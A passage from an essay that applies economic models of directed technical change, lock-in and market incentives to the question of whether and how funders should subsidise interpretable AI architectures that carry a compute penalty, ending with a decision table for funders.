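A large enough subsidy moves the scientists to the clean sector. Clean productivity then grows while dirty productivity stays constant. Once clean technology is far enough ahead, research on it is more profitable even without the subsidy, so the funder can stop paying.

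Whether a temporary subsidy has a lasting effect depends on the elasticity of substitution, ε, which measures how readily buyers switch between clean and dirty inputs when relative prices change. If ε is above 1, temporary support can permanently redirect research to the clean sector. Preventing an environmental disaster also requires dirty production to stop growing. With the values that Acemoglu and colleagues use, temporary support can achieve this only if ε is at least 1.5. Between 1 and 1.5, research stays in the clean sector, but preventing a disaster requires permanent regulation. If ε is below 1, the inputs are complements, and a temporary subsidy has no lasting effect on which sector scientists work in.

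Interpretable and ordinary language models that do the same jobs are probably close substitutes, which sounds encouraging. But high substitutability helps only after the constrained design has caught up. In the model, the reward for clean research relative to dirty research is roughly

(A_clean / A_dirty)^((1 − α)(ε − 1))

if research is equally easy in both sectors and we ignore the progress made in the current period. The parameter α is the share of income spent on machines, which Acemoglu and colleagues set at one third. As a rough translation to AI, let 1/m stand for the productivity ratio. Suppose the subsidy ends when m has fallen to 1.5. With ε = 3, research on constrained models is 58 percent as rewarding as research on ordinary ones. With ε = 10, it is 9 percent as rewarding, and almost everyone would go back to ordinary models.

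Cutting m from 8 to 1.5 isn't enough for support to end safely. In the climate model, the clean technology has to become roughly as good as the dirty one or slightly better, depending on ε. Solar power can do that because it can become cheaper than coal. An interpretable model can't stay ahead for long on performance alone, because developers of ordinary models can copy any design that works better. Even with a fixed multiple, the best we can hope for is m = 1, and research on constrained designs will continue without support only if someone values interpretability itself.

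A diverging penalty also invalidates the model's productivity equation, in which a sector's productivity stays constant if no scientist works on it. Under a diverging penalty, the ordinary design's advantage over the constrained one grows whenever developers buy more compute, even if nobody researches the ordinary design. If every scientist worked on constrained models and divided m by 1.4 a year, the productivity ratio would still fall by about 6 percent a year at b' = 0.12 and fivefold compute growth, so the subsidy could never end.

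A funder also can't redirect all the scientists, unlike the government in the climate model. Thousands of people will keep improving ordinary models, and any of their discoveries that don't transfer to interpretable models will raise m. Discoveries that do transfer leave m unchanged, but the main version of the climate model has no such spillovers between sectors.

Acemoglu and colleagues also consider research that makes dirty production less polluting without replacing it. Subsidies for that research have to be permanent. Tools that explain ordinary models after training, such as sparse autoencoders, seem to need permanent subsidies too, because they complement ordinary models rather than replace them, and new models will need new explanations.

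*Directed Technical Change and Environmental Economics*, a review by Dechezleprêtre and Hémous, describes ample evidence that higher fuel and energy prices redirect innovation. There is less evidence on grants. *Government Funding and the Direction of Academic Energy Research* notes that few studies establish a causal link between funding and the direction of research, and that most of those are about health.

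### Lock-in

Early adoption can also make a technology hard to displace. *Path Dependence* gives the example of railway gauges, where a gauge is worth more to a railway if connecting lines use it too. *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983) models two technologies competing for buyers who arrive in random order. Half the buyers prefer one technology and half prefer the other, but every adoption makes a technology more attractive to later buyers.

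For example, suppose some developers value an interpretable design at 20 points more than an ordinary one, and each earlier adopter of a design adds half a point to its value. Once the ordinary design is more than 40 adopters ahead, even these developers choose it, so nobody adopts the interpretable one. To change their choice, a subsidy would have to exceed 30 points at a lead of 100 adopters and 80 points at a lead of 200.

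This is why Arthur concludes that small subsidies to the excluded technology fail, while large ones can shift the whole market to it, and that timing is crucial. The abstract of *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) also describes lock-in as hard to change with standard taxes or subsidies. Ordinary transformers have some of the advantages that cause lock-in, including chips built for dense blocks of numbers, mature software and engineers who know how to train them. If those advantages account for most of m, a large, early subsidy could permanently remove much of the penalty.

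In Arthur's model, payoffs depend only on how many people have adopted each technology, but if the interpretability penalty grows with scale, they would also depend on scale. Even if a subsidy put the interpretable design in the lead, each larger generation of models would shift the comparison towards the ordinary design, so the interpretable one would have to keep gaining from adoption to hold its position. Those gains may run out, since Arthur notes that two technologies can share a market once learning levels off, and the market could then tip back to the ordinary design.

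The lock-in explanation is tentative. Arthur left it to later empirical work to determine how much of the real economy behaves this way, and m may stay at 8 simply because interpretability takes a lot of compute.

### Whether buyers or regulators would pay

If buyers will pay more for a model they can inspect, m doesn't have to reach 1. The size of the premium depends on which parts of a developer's compute the constraint affects. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI divided its 2025 compute about evenly between research and development and serving customers. It had earlier estimated that most of the research share in 2024 went to experiments and not to final training runs. Suppose, then, that a developer uses 50 units of compute to serve customers, 35 for experiments and 15 for final runs, and that m is 5:

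| What costs five times as much | Total compute | Price rise needed, if compute is half of all costs |
|---|---|---|
| Final training runs only | 160 | 30% |
| Experiments as well | 300 | 100% |
| Serving customers as well | 500 | 200% |

A hospital or a bank might pay 30 percent more, especially if it is liable for the model's mistakes. Far fewer customers would pay three times as much.

A premium may also fail to reach the company that has to do the work. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models a provider that sells access to competing firms, which bear the losses when the model misbehaves. The firms generally invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit. The provider may invest too little, because its access fees capture only part of what safer models are worth. Only the provider can build an interpretable architecture, so its underinvestment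 matters more here than the firms' overinvestment. Tsoy also assumes that safety spending never makes the model less useful, which isn't true of a constraint with m above 1, so the provider's real incentive is probably weaker than the paper implies.

Regulation can create the premium directly. In Tsoy's model, a minimum safety standard raises investment, but a strict one lowers profits and may drive the provider out of the market. If the penalty diverges, the same standard would become stricter in effect every year. A buyer or regulator who tolerates an m of 3 could support a design that starts at 1.5, but if m grew by half each year, the design would exceed that limit in less than two years.

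Another possibility is to hold developers liable for harm after it occurs. In *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, Gans (2024) models two competing technological paths and finds that liability often works better than restricting developers in advance. Liability would favour interpretable models only to the extent that they cause less harm.

A proposal described on TaxProf Blog would give tax credits and research subsidies for verifiable safety spending, including work on interpretability. A credit for every extra dollar of compute rewards inefficient designs, while a credit for research rewards attempts to reduce m. Relying on prices alone could also be wasteful. In one climate simulation by Acemoglu and colleagues, the initial carbon tax had to be 40 times as high without a research subsidy.

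Without outside money, a developer has to take the compute from something else. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models whether to take it from customers or from research on more capable models. The answer depends partly on how much compute already goes to that research. According to one developer's accounts for 2026, at least 73 percent of its compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. At that level, slowing capability research is the cheaper option in Gan's model. Gan also finds that safety spending should come early, because knowledge gained early reduces every later risk. That argument applies to research on m but not to extra training compute, which developers have to buy again for each model.

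### Running costs and scarce text

Two designs with the same m can cost very different amounts to run after training. Suppose a constrained design needs the same arithmetic per parameter as the baseline, and developers use the extra training compute to increase model size and training text by the same factor. The model is then √m times as large and costs about √m times as much to run, which is about 2.2 times as much when m is 5 and 10 times as much when m is 100.

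The ParityTransformer is probably much cheaper to run than its training multiple suggests, because most of its extra training cost comes from needing more text. If its overhead per token is similar after training, each answer costs about a fifth more than one from an ordinary model of the same size. Weight-sparse transformers, however, incur their full extra cost with every use. A one-off grant can pay for extra training but not for a running cost that grows with the number of users.

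Designs that need more text have a different problem. With an even split, an m of 100 calls for ten times as much text as the baseline uses, and a funder can't buy text that doesn't exist. Suppose the baseline follows the published Chinchilla law, is on its compute-optimal frontier and already uses all the text available. Suppose also that the constraint raises the parameter and data terms of the loss by the same proportion. The constrained model can then catch up only by getting bigger:

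| m when more text is available | Compute needed with the baseline's text, as a multiple of the baseline's |
|---|---|
| 5 | 7 |
| 20 | about 150 |
| 50 or more | no amount is enough |

At m = 50, even an infinitely large model would only match the baseline, because the data term alone is as large as the baseline's whole reducible loss. A fixed multiple can therefore turn into a diverging one when text runs out. Repeated or synthetic text might relax the limit. The limit doesn't apply if the penalty comes entirely from extra arithmetic per token, since the constrained model then needs no more text than the baseline. Before paying for compute, a funder should find out how much of m comes from extra tokens, extra parameters and extra arithmetic per token.

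### Does the exponent decide the matter?

A diverging penalty eventually exceeds any fixed one, but it may do so only at a scale no one will reach. For example, suppose the fixed penalty is a multiple of 100, and the diverging one is 5 at 10^20 operations and grows because b' is 0.14 instead of 0.15. The largest training run whose compute was publicly known by mid-2026 used about 5 × 10^26 operations, according to Epoch AI. The diverging penalty is 15 at that scale, 25 after another thousandfold increase, and 100 only at about 10^38 operations. If b' is 0.12, it passes 100 at 1.6 × 10^25 operations, well below the largest known run, so the size of the difference in exponents matters as much as whether there is one.

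Compute growth may also slow. Epoch AI estimates that frontier training runs have been getting 1.4 times as long each year and will reach about nine months around 2027, beyond which longer runs stop making economic sense. If that trend ended and nothing else changed, compute growth would fall from 5 times to about 3.6 times a year, just below the 3.8 times at which research that divides m by 1.4 a year would hold m steady. Epoch AI also expects that once the top developers hold a much larger share of the world's compute, their growth will depend more on total chip production. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year. If training compute grew at that rate, the same research would cut m from 8 to about 4.7 in five years, even with b' = 0.12.

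The multiple m can be expressed as a delay. If a developer uses as much compute on a constrained model as the leader uses on an ordinary one, and frontier compute grows fivefold a year, a fixed m of 5 puts the developer one year behind and a fixed m of 100 puts it 2.9 years behind. With b' = 0.12, the delay grows by about 0.2 years every year, so a developer who starts one year behind is two years behind after five years. With b' = 0.14, the developer falls another year behind only after 15 years. Some users could accept these delays, but only if they really want the interpretability, because by the time a constrained model reaches a given performance, an older ordinary model offers the same performance at a much lower price.

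For a funder who needs a model of a given ability, the exponent hardly matters beyond that level of ability. An interpretable model that is good enough to read medical scans or check contracts has to reach one particular loss, and the compute multiple m at that loss is a single number. Cheaper hardware then lowers the cost of the model each year. Epoch AI finds that AI chips have delivered 49 percent more performance per dollar each year since 2023. If that continued, a model with m = 100 would cost in 11.5 years what its ordinary equivalent costs today. If research also divided m by 1.4 each year, the wait would be a little over six years.

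*Safety tax functions*, an essay on the general problem, treats the necessary spending on safety as a curve that changes with capability. It tentatively ranks the curve's peak as the biggest obstacle to coordination, followed by how suddenly the peak arrives and how long it lasts, and then by the level at which the curve finally settles. For an interpretability penalty, the exponent is mostly informative about the end of the curve. A funder who has to get developers through a critical few years should care more about the largest m within those years.

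The exponent still matters to anyone who wants interpretable models to keep pace with the frontier indefinitely, because it determines whether support can ever end. But the size of m, the rate at which research reduces it, and the length of the horizon can each reverse the decision.

### A decision table

The table assumes compute grows fivefold each year. "Slowly rising" means m grows by up to about 15 percent a year, as with b' = 0.14. "Quickly rising" means it grows by 50 percent or more a year, as with b' = 0.12. These thresholds are judgements, and a large premium or a shortage of text would change them.

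| m today | Trend | Horizon | Best use of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2 | Fixed | Any | Demonstration runs and help for early adopters, since buyers may cover the rest |
| 5 to 10 | Fixed | Any | Efficiency research until m is close to what buyers will tolerate |
| 100 or more | Fixed | One level of ability | Efficiency research, with cheaper chips doing part of the work |
| 100 or more | Fixed | Keeping up with the frontier | Only research that could cut m at least tenfold, or a different design |
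| 5 to 10 | Slowly rising | Up to about ten years | The same as for a fixed penalty, as long as research cuts m faster than it grows |
| 5 to 10 | Quickly rising | One level of ability | The same as for a fixed penalty, using m at that level |
| 5 to 10 | Quickly rising | Keeping up for five years or more | Exponent research, with efficiency research to buy time |
| 100 or more | Quickly rising | Keeping up with the frontier | Small exploratory grants and no compute subsidy |
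| Any | Unknown | More than one generation of models | Measuring the trend before anything else |

Most funders are now in the last row. A proper scaling comparison for the ParityTransformer would cost roughly $100,000 for both families, and the subsidy for a single $10 million run with m = 5 costs about 400 times as much.
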